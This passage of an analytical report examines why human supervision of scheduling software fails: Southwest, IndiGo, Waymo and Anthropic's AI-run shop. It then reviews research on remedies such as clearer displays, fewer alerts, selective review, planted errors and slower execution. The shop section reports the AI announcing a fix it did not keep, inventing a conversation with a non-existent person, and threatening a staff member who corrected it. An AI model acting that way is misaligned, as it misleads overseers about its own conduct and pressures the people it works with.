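About a quarter of the airline's flight crews start and finish work at Denver or Chicago Midway. They usually fly for three days at a time, so a pilot who couldn't leave Denver on Thursday was also missing from flights elsewhere on Friday and Saturday. Schedulers had to record each change before SkySolver could assign the crew to another flight. They fell behind, so the software worked from records that put people in the wrong places.

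Suppose schedulers can record 100 changes an hour, and the storm produces 130. After a day, they are 720 changes behind, and each new change waits more than seven hours. SkySolver may then assign a flight from Denver to a pilot who left for Phoenix that morning, which creates another change to record. If the airline cancels most of its flights in advance and new changes fall to 40 an hour, the schedulers can clear the backlog in 12 hours. This is probably why the cut on 26 December worked, although it cancelled many flights that had aircraft and crews.

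Watterson insists that the software never stopped working. In Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*, he says the storm exposed a gap in the software, which was good at planning ahead but could not catch up on changes that had already happened. Unusually for supervisors, the schedulers had to supply the software with its data. They in turn depended on phone calls from crews, some of whom waited on hold for hours. If a scheduler had stopped entering changes to think about the overall plan, the records would have fallen further out of date.

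A lack of pilots doesn't explain the failure well. In a memo on 23 December, an airline vice president blamed sickness, fatigue and too few volunteers for overtime. But Murray reports that 1,000 to 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers because the airline had no flights for them to operate from where they were. He also says that very few of the cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain and first officer, though this is weaker evidence because the assignments were often wrong by then. The airline may well have had too few schedulers, since Murray says it had none on reserve.

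The chair of the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee opened the hearing by saying that many airlines had recovered quickly from the same storm (*Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023). Some of them also used SkySolver, which suggests that Southwest's procedures and mix of systems mattered more than that program. The comparison isn't perfect, since the storm hit two of Southwest's largest bases at once.

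The union had warned Southwest about its crew scheduling since 2014. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida caused a similar breakdown, with more than 2,200 cancellations at a cost of $75 million. On 7 November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that the airline was one thunderstorm or one router failure away from "a complete meltdown". Later that month, Southwest's chief executive told reporters that the airline had grown faster than its tools, but there was too little time to replace the scheduling system before the storm.

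The $140 million penalty that followed concerned breaches of consumer protection law, though it is sometimes taken as a verdict on the scheduling. A regulator can penalise an airline for how it treats stranded passengers without deciding whether anybody should have spotted the problem sooner. Southwest settled without accepting the findings, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) later amended the penalty.

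### IndiGo's rosters run out of slack

The Indian airline IndiGo had much longer notice of its problem. India's aviation regulator tightened the limits on pilots' working hours in two steps, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. From 3 to 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. Business Standard's *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December* reports over 4,200 cancellations in the first nine days of the month.

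The Week's *IndiGo flight disruptions Panel submits probe report to DGCA* (2025) reports that the regulator had repeatedly told IndiGo to prepare, and that delays began spreading through the schedule in late November. According to Onmanorama's *DGCA panel submits probe report on IndiGo flight disruptions* (2025), the airline admitted that it had not anticipated how many crew it would need. Its planners could in principle have tested the December roster against the new limits before November. Once flights were late, the remaining choices were mostly to cancel flights or ask for exemptions from the rules.

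The Pioneer's *IndiGo has adequate pilots after February 10* reports that the regulator cited "mismanagement of adequate flight crew", rather than a shortage of pilots, along with shortcomings in software support and management. News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, adds that the airline had focused on getting the most work from its crews and aircraft, which left little spare capacity in the rosters.

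An airline can have enough pilots in total and still be short every day. Suppose it has 100 pilots and its flights need 95. If a new rest rule cuts the hours each pilot can work by 6%, the 100 pilots can do the work of 94, and the roster is one short before anyone is ill. If its flights needed only 88, the airline would still have enough. But software that minimises idle crew time will treat those 12 spare pilots as waste, just as it would have removed the slack that Bob, the chemical plant's scheduler, kept for emergencies.

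If correction means running the schedule under the full rules, it took more than two months. On 6 December the regulator approved two exemptions, which were to end on 10 February 2026. The Wire's *DGCA Fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 Crore After December Flight Chaos* reports that the regulator fined the airline 222 million rupees in total and cautioned its chief executive.

The full inquiry report is confidential, so outsiders can't check which software failed to give support, what its users saw or who first raised the alarm. The regulator also had an interest in the outcome, because it had set the timetable for the new rules. The Wire reports that a parliamentary panel found both the regulator's and the airline's replies evasive.

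### Waymo's cars ask for help all at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the failure affected up to 130,000 customers and that driverless Waymo taxis stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They usually cross on their own, but sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm that it is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But a sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and some delayed answers added to the congestion.

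The cars sent requests for help automatically, so nobody had to notice a hidden error, but the people answering received too many requests at once. If cars requested help at one crossing in twenty, 7,000 crossings would produce 350 requests, which a small team could easily handle over a whole day. If half of them came in a single hour and each took a minute, two people would have 55 unanswered at the end of that hour. The fan-out formulas fail in the same way when one bridge closure affects every van at once.

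Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo took its cars off the road that day by directing them to pull over and park, then returning them to their depots in waves. The company also announced a software update so that its cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue, but a person would also check fewer crossings. This is safe only if most of the requests were unnecessary. The number of successful crossings doesn't show whether they were, because it includes crossings that a person had confirmed.

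In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power and block the roads at once, making it much harder to park the cars and drive them back to their depots.

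### A shop run by a language model

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs' staff to do the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes what went wrong.

Customers caught some errors, but correcting them was harder. The model offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A supervisor who read only the announcement would have thought the problem was solved.

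On 31 March, the model described a conversation about restocking with a person at Andon Labs who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the model threatened to look for another restocking service. It didn't return to normal until the next day. It also bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the shop's sharpest loss. Customers benefit from prices that are too low and have little reason to report them, so a shop that relies on customers to find mistakes will get many more complaints about prices that are too high.

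Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools and another AI agent as the manager. The shop lost money less often. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, both agents liked the idea, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. That employee caught the error before it did any harm, but only because they happened to know an obscure law. The managing agent missed the problem, probably because both agents were versions of the same model and had similar blind spots.

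The company that made the model chose these stories, which don't show what share of errors people caught. Many customers were AI specialists who enjoyed testing the model, so they probably caused and found more errors than ordinary customers would.

### Did monitoring fail?

In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (2006), Thomas Sheridan and Eric Nadler examined 37 accidents in aviation, other vehicles, process control and other complex systems, and drew lessons about design, procedures, management and training.

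Jefferson County would fit under all four headings. The routes left out two schools, nobody had a procedure for checking the plan's quality, managers kept the depots out of the planning, and the coordinators had one training session in July. A list like this makes it harder to blame a single inattentive person, but it doesn't show which change would have prevented the failure, which depends more on whether anyone noticed the problem in time to act.

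| Case | What people missed | What people reported but could not get corrected in time | Shortage of staff or slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson County | Faults in the routes, until July | Expected lateness at more than 70 schools | Too few drivers, and three weeks for repairs |
| Southwest | The true location of many crews | Weaknesses in crew scheduling, since 2014 | Probably too few schedulers |
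| IndiGo | How many crew the new rules would require | The regulator's instructions to prepare | Too little spare time in the rosters |
| Waymo | No hidden error reported | Requests that waited too long for an answer | Too few people for the peak |

These accounts offer little evidence that schedules failed because a supervisor wasn't paying attention. Inattention comes closest to explaining the IndiGo case, where the regulator found that planning had failed to identify weaknesses. But that finding concerns managers who spent several months preparing for a rule change, and gives little indication of how carefully crew controllers watched the roster in December. In Jefferson County, the three people who followed the project did monitor it badly, because they accepted charts that couldn't show whether buses would be on time. The coordinators, who did the detailed checking, found the faults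 soon after they could look.

Southwest is harder to classify. The schedulers knew they were behind, but Watterson says that communication between the control centre, the airports and crew scheduling broke down as the disruption grew. Each group could therefore see its own problems but not how bad the overall situation was. Afterwards, the airline improved a dashboard that warns of approaching trouble and arranged for extra staff to step in at the first sign of a backlog. It evidently thought it had reacted too late and with too few people. The airline decided to cut the schedule two days after the schedulers were overwhelmed, and normal service returned four days after that.

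The Jefferson County coordinators could find errors but had no power to postpone the start of term. After the first day of school, the district lost six school days. If it had started a week late, it would have lost five, and the coordinators would have had more time to fix errors. But nobody knew in early August that the schools would have to close, so postponement was a less obvious choice then than it seems now. If the superintendent had postponed the start and the buses had then run well, many parents would have concluded that the delay was unnecessary.

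### Hindsight and the failures that never happened

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew an ending judged it more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Similarly, once investigators know that the buses were late, earlier complaints about the routes look like clear warnings.

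The Jefferson County audit's survey of principals is weak evidence on this point. In it, 77% said they had many concerns when they first saw the new routes. But the auditors asked them between December 2023 and early January 2024, after months of late buses, and some may have remembered being more worried than they were. The auditors also found that few district staff had kept notes of meetings or the reasons for decisions. The list of more than 70 schools is much better evidence, because managers had it before the first day and could not have adjusted it to fit what happened.

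Murray's podcast warning also came before the failure, but its timing is not strong evidence of foresight. He reports that Southwest had a major operational failure every 18 months on average from 2011. If failures come at random at that rate, the chance of one in any given six weeks is about 8%, so if a union issued such a warning every few months, a failure would eventually follow one of them within six weeks. His warning is more convincing about the cause, because he and the union had singled out crew scheduling, and the October 2021 breakdown had already shown how it could fail.

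To judge how useful warnings are, an investigator would also need to know how many were not followed by a failure. Suppose staff warn about 40 new schedules, of which 4 fail badly and 36 turn out to be acceptable. Inquiries into the 4 failures would each find that managers had ignored a warning, which sounds damning, but they would not count the other 36 warnings. Some of those may have been false alarms, while others may have led somebody to fix the problem. A firm needs to know which, because it should welcome more warnings that lead to fixes.

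Successful supervision produces even less evidence. Suppose supervisors across an industry catch 190 of 200 serious errors in a year. Nobody investigates those 190, but the other ten may each lead to an inquiry. The ten reports would include no case in which a person prevented the damage, so a reader could not tell from them whether supervisors had caught 95% of 200 errors or none of ten.

The choice of cases adds another bias. Official inquiries tend to cover sudden public failures, in which everyone soon knows that something is wrong, because stranded passengers and children attract reporters, senators and auditors. We learn much less from these inquiries about errors that stay hidden for months. If a warehouse slowly fills with the wrong shoes, the company can write off the loss without explaining who noticed it or when.

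Testimony about a failure occasionally mentions a success. While explaining Southwest's December 2022 cancellations to the Senate, Watterson said that several snowstorms had hit Denver in January 2023, and that Southwest still ranked third for punctuality among the ten largest US airlines that month. He didn't say whether the schedulers had done anything differently or the storms had been milder, and investigators had no reason to find out.

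## Tests of remedies: clearer displays, fewer alerts, practice and slower execution

When a schedule fails despite human supervision, the supervisors have often noticed the problem too late, faced too many problems at once, or run out of time to correct it. Researchers have tested remedies for each of these difficulties, but seldom with planners or dispatchers. Most participants were students, and much of the newest evidence comes from medicine. The results therefore show which remedies can work, but not how much they would help in a planning office.

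### Norman's case for better feedback

In *The "problem" of automation* (1990), the psychologist Donald Norman argued that poor feedback causes the difficulties that people blame on too much automation. He compared a captain who hands the aircraft to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. Neither captain is flying, but if an engine slowly loses power, the first officer will probably mention that the aircraft keeps pulling to one side. The autopilot compensates without any signal until it reaches its limit, and the captain then takes over an aircraft already in trouble.

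Rostering software can hide a problem in the same way. If pilots keep calling in sick and the software covers each gap with a reserve crew, the roster stays complete until no reserves are left. A planner who saw the reserves fall from six to four to one would have several days to act.

Norman thought automation had reached an awkward middle level. It could take over people's work, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or give the feedback that colleagues naturally give each other. He wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. He added in a later essay that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors come to expect it to do its job.

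Norman did not test this argument by giving one group of operators better feedback than another. A dispatcher also could not follow continual feedback from forty vans. A good first officer says little until something changes. The nearest equivalent in software may be a display of how close the plan is to its limits, such as the number of crews still in reserve.

### Understanding the plan or the program

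Factories often use software to build the production schedule and have a person repair it when something changes. Cegarra and Hoc (2008), in *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency*, examined how the choice of algorithm affects these repairs. They distinguished understanding the result from understanding the algorithm that produced it. The result is easier to understand when the schedule looks the way a scheduler expects.

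For example, a paint factory might always run pale colours before dark ones to reduce cleaning. A scheduler who expects this order will notice a white job among black ones without knowing how the software works. To understand the algorithm, the scheduler would have to follow how it weighs cleaning time against delivery dates for every job.

Cegarra and Hoc found that people needed understandable results to perform well, and that such results limited complacency. Trying to understand the algorithm took so much effort that people performed poorly. This seems to conflict with the finding that the British signallers intervened less if they felt they understood Automatic Route Setting. But the signallers had used one system for years, whereas a scheduler who repairs a plan has to work out the software's reasons while the factory waits.

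Schedules that look familiar may cost more, because the software has to reject cheaper plans that look unusual. A firm can measure the difference by running the software with and without the rule about colours. If the familiar schedule costs 1% more, the firm pays that 1% to make errors easier to see.

### An explanation before the task and a confidence figure during it

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of transparency with students who steered a simulated ship to avoid another. Software advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The rules the students had learned favoured a right turn, and in an earlier study students had often rejected the software's advice to turn left, even when it was correct.

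For the first experiment, the researchers built the rule into the software and told 72 students that the software took it into account. The students accepted 61% of correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study. They also accepted less of the wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%. A good explanation should have both effects. However, the earlier study tested a different year's students, and the researchers had since changed the software and the scoring as well as the instructions. They also report in one place that safety improved and in another that it did not.

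In the second experiment, half of the 56 students also saw the software's confidence in each recommendation. These students accepted 75% of all advice to turn and 61% of the wrong advice, compared with 72% and 51% for the others. Chance could easily explain both differences.

| Difficulty of the encounter | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
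| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

The confidence figures tracked the software's accuracy poorly, varying by at most 15 points while accuracy varied by about 40. The students also learned their score after every encounter, and both groups accepted less advice in hard encounters than in easy ones. They may have learned from these scores what they would otherwise have got from the confidence figure. A roster planner gets no such feedback, so a well-calibrated figure could be more useful at work than the figures were in this study. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which transparency generally improved accuracy and speed, unlike in their own study.

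### Showing what the software intends and what it lacks

An accurate explanation does not always help. The software could show that it ordered no milk because the stock record lists forty cases and forecast sales are thirty-five. The explanation would be the same if the milk had been thrown away, and it may make the decision more convincing.

A more useful display would show that nobody has counted the milk for 19 days and that the tills have recorded no milk sales since yesterday. If the stock record were correct, the tills would probably have recorded some sales. A designer can test any proposed display by asking whether it would change if the decision were wrong.

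Showing what the software will do next also lets people check its plans before they are carried out. If the display shows that a lorry will go to the north depot, a dispatcher who knows the loading bay there is low can check whether the lorry will fit before it leaves. Signallers can't do this with Automatic Route Setting, because it doesn't show which route it will set next. If the display also showed that the software has no height data for the depot, the dispatcher would know to check the height.

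In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues published an experiment in which software recommended plans for several unmanned vehicles. Its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intentions. People made better choices when the display also showed the software's reasoning and uncertainty, and they didn't take longer or report a heavier workload. By contrast, when Gagan Bansal and colleagues added explanations to an AI system's answers in a 2021 study, people accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers.

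A difference between the two tasks may explain the results. Mercado's participants had information that the software lacked, so they could see from its reasoning where that information mattered. Bansal's participants mostly had the same text as the AI, and the explanation mainly gave them reasons to agree.

Language models could let a supervisor ask about a schedule in ordinary words. Powell and Riccardi (2025), in *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems*, found that a general-purpose model answered several complex questions well, but the quality of its answers varied. A supervisor who needs those answers to judge the schedule would have trouble telling which ones are good.

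### Alerts that are mostly false

Exception alerts are supposed to save the supervisor from reading everything. Suppose a retailer's software produces 10,000 order lines a day, 20 of them wrong, and one planner can properly check 120 alerts a day at four minutes each. The table compares two alert settings, assuming the planner picks alerts at random and every check is perfect.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
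|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders that trigger an alert | 95%, or 19 | 80%, or 16 |
| Sound orders that trigger an alert | 5%, or 499 | 1%, or about 100 |
| Alerts that point to a real error | 1 in 27 | 1 in 7 |
| Time needed to check every alert | 34.5 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Errors the planner finds in a day | 4.4 | 16 |

The sensitive setting detects more errors, but the planner finds fewer of them because most of the alerts go unchecked. Ranking the alerts better would reduce this difference. But the strict setting misses four errors a day, and a planner who relies on alerts will not look for them.

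High false-alarm rates are common in other fields. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. It also cites rates of 85% to 99.4% for invalid alarms in hospitals, which measurably slow staff responses to real events.

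Frequent false alerts don't always make people stop responding. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published an analysis of almost 500 collision alerts at five American air traffic control centres. About 45% were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones. They had often begun to move the aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, but a stock planner may have only the alert.

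Alerts based on a system's low confidence can also be mostly false alarms. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked the 40 items a language model was least confident about and agreed with the model on 35. They also checked 24 other items chosen at random and agreed with the model on all of them. The low-confidence items probably contained more errors, but if both groups had the same error rate, chance alone would put all five disagreements among the 40 about 9% of the time.

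Conklin and colleagues suggest holding back minor alerts when the supervisor is busy. Their example is a submarine, where the software would estimate the crew's workload from the vessel's depth, its manoeuvres and the number of nearby ships. A dispatch system could use the number of late vans and waiting calls. Serious errors may be most likely when the supervisor is busy, so their design separately lowers the alert threshold when the risk of an attack rises. They have not tested the design, and they describe the link between such measurements and a person's performance as a hypothesis.

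### Choosing what a person reviews

In selective review, the software's decision takes effect without a check if some signal suggests that it is reliable, and goes to a person if not. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of decisions that take effect without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed decisions that are right after review. If 70% of decisions skip review and 95% of them are right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, then 93.5% of all decisions are right. Reviewing more decisions would lower that share if 95% of the additional ones would have been right without review and reviewers still got only 90% of them right.

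*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much review different AI systems need. Sixteen systems answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan, and gave a confidence level for each answer. The researchers used half of the cases to choose the confidence level below which a person would review an answer, then tested that choice on the other half.

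Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. Reaching a reliability target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. At 1,000 cases a day and four minutes per review, that is a difference of more than six hours of work a day. Sonnet 5 required less review because its confidence better indicated which answers were wrong.

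The target was low for most business purposes. The published figures imply that about 22% of GPT-5.4's unreviewed answers and 16% of Sonnet 5's were wrong. Some systems also gave confidence figures too coarse to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and the procedure could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

No reviewers took part in the test, so the 39.2% and 29.6% depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. They calculated that GPT-5.4's arrangement would miss the target if reviewers got fewer than about 80% right, while Sonnet 5's would still meet it at 68%. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians reassessed the urgency of some of their earlier cases and agreed with their own first judgment 76% of the time on average. Different clinicians agreed with each other on about 60% of cases. The task was different,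 but these results suggest that 90% is optimistic when the right answer is a matter of judgment.

The signal used to select cases for human review can matter more than the choice of AI system. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compares ways to choose which patient records clinicians should check after a language model has processed them. The table shows how many records clinicians had to review before the remaining error rate fell to 5%.

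| How the records were chosen | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's confidence | 62.2% |
| By a score based on the evidence in the record | 44.6% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

Another signal comes from running the software several times and comparing its answers. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) reports that when at least 98% of unreviewed diagnoses had to be correct, agreement between runs let 61% of cases skip review, but it required five complete runs per case. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words did not let any cases skip review.

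These results may not carry over to stock orders. Five runs of an ordering program would all read the same incorrect stock record and order no milk. Because the runs agreed, the system would not send the order to the manager for review. Detecting such errors requires evidence that the program did not use, such as the date of the last stock count.

### Limits on items per reviewer

A firm can also limit how much one person reviews. For decades, American law has limited technicians who screen for cervical cancer to 100 slides in 24 hours. In 2013, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended an average of no more than 70 a day when software selects the areas to look at. Laboratories must also have someone re-examine at least 10% of the slides that a technician has judged normal. Logs of overrides don't provide this kind of check on accepted decisions.

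A limit on how many recommendations a planner reviews only helps if the firm decides what happens to the unreviewed ones. The planner with 400 recommendations and time for 120 proper checks would leave 280 unreviewed. If the software sends those orders anyway, the limit makes only the reviewed orders safer. If the software holds them back, the firm needs more planners or will have empty shelves. The limit at least makes this choice visible, whereas glancing at all 400 makes it look as if someone has checked them properly.

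*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes rotating staff and teaching them to recognise the signs of fatigue. Both ideas fit the evidence that breaks can restore attention, but the paper does not test them. Rotation could also cause scheduling problems, because a planner who takes over a colleague's region does not know which of its shops keep poor records.

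### Practice with failures

People who have seen a system fail tend to check it more carefully than people who have only heard that it can. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, though not all of it. The experiment was too short to show how long the effect lasts.

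Planted errors extend this practice into daily work. Software at many airports adds images of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners whether they noticed them. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people who searched cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a later laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues reduced such misses by adding short periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback.

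A retailer could put false orders into a planner's queue and delete them before they reach a supplier. Suppose 2 orders in 1,000 are wrong and the retailer adds 18 false ones. In the earlier model of suspicion scores, a planner who treated all 20 alike would lower the threshold for flagging an order and catch 84% of the real errors instead of 44%. The planner would catch 0.8 more real errors per 1,000 orders but make about 145 more needless checks. If missing an error is as bad as making 50 needless checks, the false orders do more harm than good. They would do more good than harm if missing an error were worse than making about 180 needless checks, or if planners were already checking less than they should.

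Planted errors also measure how well planners catch errors, and this may be their greater value. A planner who catches 12 of 20 has an estimated hit rate of 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of error the firm plants, and a broken refrigerator is harder to plant than an extra zero on an order. If the software fails to delete a planted order, the false order goes through as a real one.

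Doing the task by hand from time to time can also help. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people watched automated engine gauges while they did other tasks. Some took over the gauges for ten minutes midway through. After the automation resumed, they noticed more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

The manual work should exercise the skills that fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 2014 study and found that their hand-flying skills had mostly survived years of automation. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and deciding what to do next. This suggests that a route planner should build one depot's routes from scratch each week and explain the choices, rather than type in changes that the software proposes. If this takes four hours, it uses a tenth of a 40-hour week. The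 firm can make up for some of that time by comparing the planner's routes with the software's, since a large difference may reveal a constraint that the software lacks.

Another approach is to make approval slower or harder. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to counter "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gives some support. When people had to do something before relying on an AI system's advice, such as decide for themselves first, they followed bad advice less often than when they saw the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that chose its software by user satisfaction would tend to reject those designs.

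Firms could also look for signs that scrutiny is fading, such as falling review times, but planners also get faster as they learn. A better sign might be a shrinking gap between review times for easy and difficult items. A planner who used to spend 30 seconds on routine orders and four minutes on unusual ones, and now spends 20 seconds on both, has probably stopped investigating. If managers set targets for review time, though, planners can meet them by leaving the screen open while they do something else.

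### Slower execution

Software can decide quickly and still wait before it acts. Suppose a planner checks new orders every hour and has a 50% chance of catching an error at each check. The planner catches no errors before they take effect if the software sends its orders immediately, but catches 75% of them if it holds every order for two hours, which allows two checks. The gain is smaller if the errors look normal.

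The harm from waiting depends on the task. Ordering software that finishes at six in the morning can hold its order until shortly before the supplier's noon cut-off and miss only a few hours of new sales data. Routing software can't wait two hours when a bridge closes, but it could replan less often. The experiment with prompts to replan for unmanned vehicles suggests that this would help.

Factories have long frozen the first few weeks of a schedule to limit changes. V. Sridharan, William Berry and V. Udayabhanu simulated this practice in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* (1987) and found that a factory could freeze up to about half of its planning period with only a small rise in costs. The simulation did not include human supervisors, so it does not show how many more errors people would catch in a stable schedule.

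Limits on single changes are simpler. A retailer might require approval for any order more than 20% above the previous one. That would stop an order for 10,000 cases that should have been for 100, but software that raised its order by 20% every day would reach about two and a half times the original amount in five days without triggering the rule. A limit based on normal sales would prevent this, but it would also block a correct, unusually large order before a festival. The agents with the lowest costs in the beer game had limits on their orders, but they also had shared data and better instructions, so it is unclear how much the limits contributed.

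A firm can also try a new version of its software in a few places first. Suppose a faulty setting costs $100 per shop per day in a chain of 1,000 shops. If staff in any affected shop would notice the fault within three days, a trial in 50 shops would lose $15,000 instead of $300,000. But a smaller fault might only become detectable after 20,000 shop-days of data. All 1,000 shops would produce that in 20 days, while 50 shops would need 400 days, and at $100 per shop per day the loss would be $2 million either way. A trial therefore protects best against obvious faults. Comparing the 50 shops with the others can shorten the wait by removing variation that affects all shops, such as changes in sales caused by the weather.

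### Automatic checks, restored states and fallback schedules

Some errors can be found without human judgment. In Jefferson County, a program that compared the list of students with the list of bus stops could have found the missing schools and students in seconds, on the day the routes arrived. But such checks cover only the constraints that someone has written down, and passing them can create false confidence. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident in defective programs that had passed every automatic check. Listing on the schedule what nobody has checked, such as loading times, might reduce this false confidence.

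When a check finds an error, restoring an earlier version may not be enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed tasks by groups of AI agents. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 cases. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have repeated. A language model classified the failures, so the counts are approximate.

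Wang and colleagues also report that 72% of the failures contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. They recommend having separate reviewers read this evidence. They warn that agents restored to an earlier state can repeat actions that already took effect, including payments. A restored ordering system could likewise send a supplier the same order twice.

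A fallback schedule gives supervisors something safe to switch to when they can no longer repair the current one. Southwest might have recovered sooner if it had prepared its reduced schedule in advance and agreed when to use it, but one airline's recovery isn't enough evidence to establish that.

Deciding when to switch to the fallback is hard because a good decision will often look like an overreaction. Suppose the fallback cancels 1,000 flights and reliably prevents a collapse that would cancel 10,000. The airline should use it whenever the chance of a collapse is above 10%. If the chance is 20%, four out of five such decisions will cancel 1,000 flights on a day when the normal schedule would not have collapsed. A written rule, such as switching when the backlog of crew changes reaches four hours, protects the supervisor who makes the decision.

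### Laws that assume a person can oversee

As a safeguard, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

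These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers a list of sensitive uses, including software that assigns work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. Rostering software that gives the best shifts to the highest-rated drivers would probably count as high-risk, while software that orders milk would not.

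The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery firms. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms will have to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and evaluate those systems' effects on workers at least every two years. The overseers must have the training and authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This protection addresses the fear of being blamed for an override, which better displays can't remove.

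The directive also says that a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If software proposed 300 suspensions and one person approved them all in an hour, that person would spend an average of 12 seconds on each. Neither law sets a maximum number of decisions per reviewer or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A platform could therefore meet the staffing and training requirements without knowing whether its overseers notice mistakes. It could find out by planting errors or having decisions reviewed a second time.
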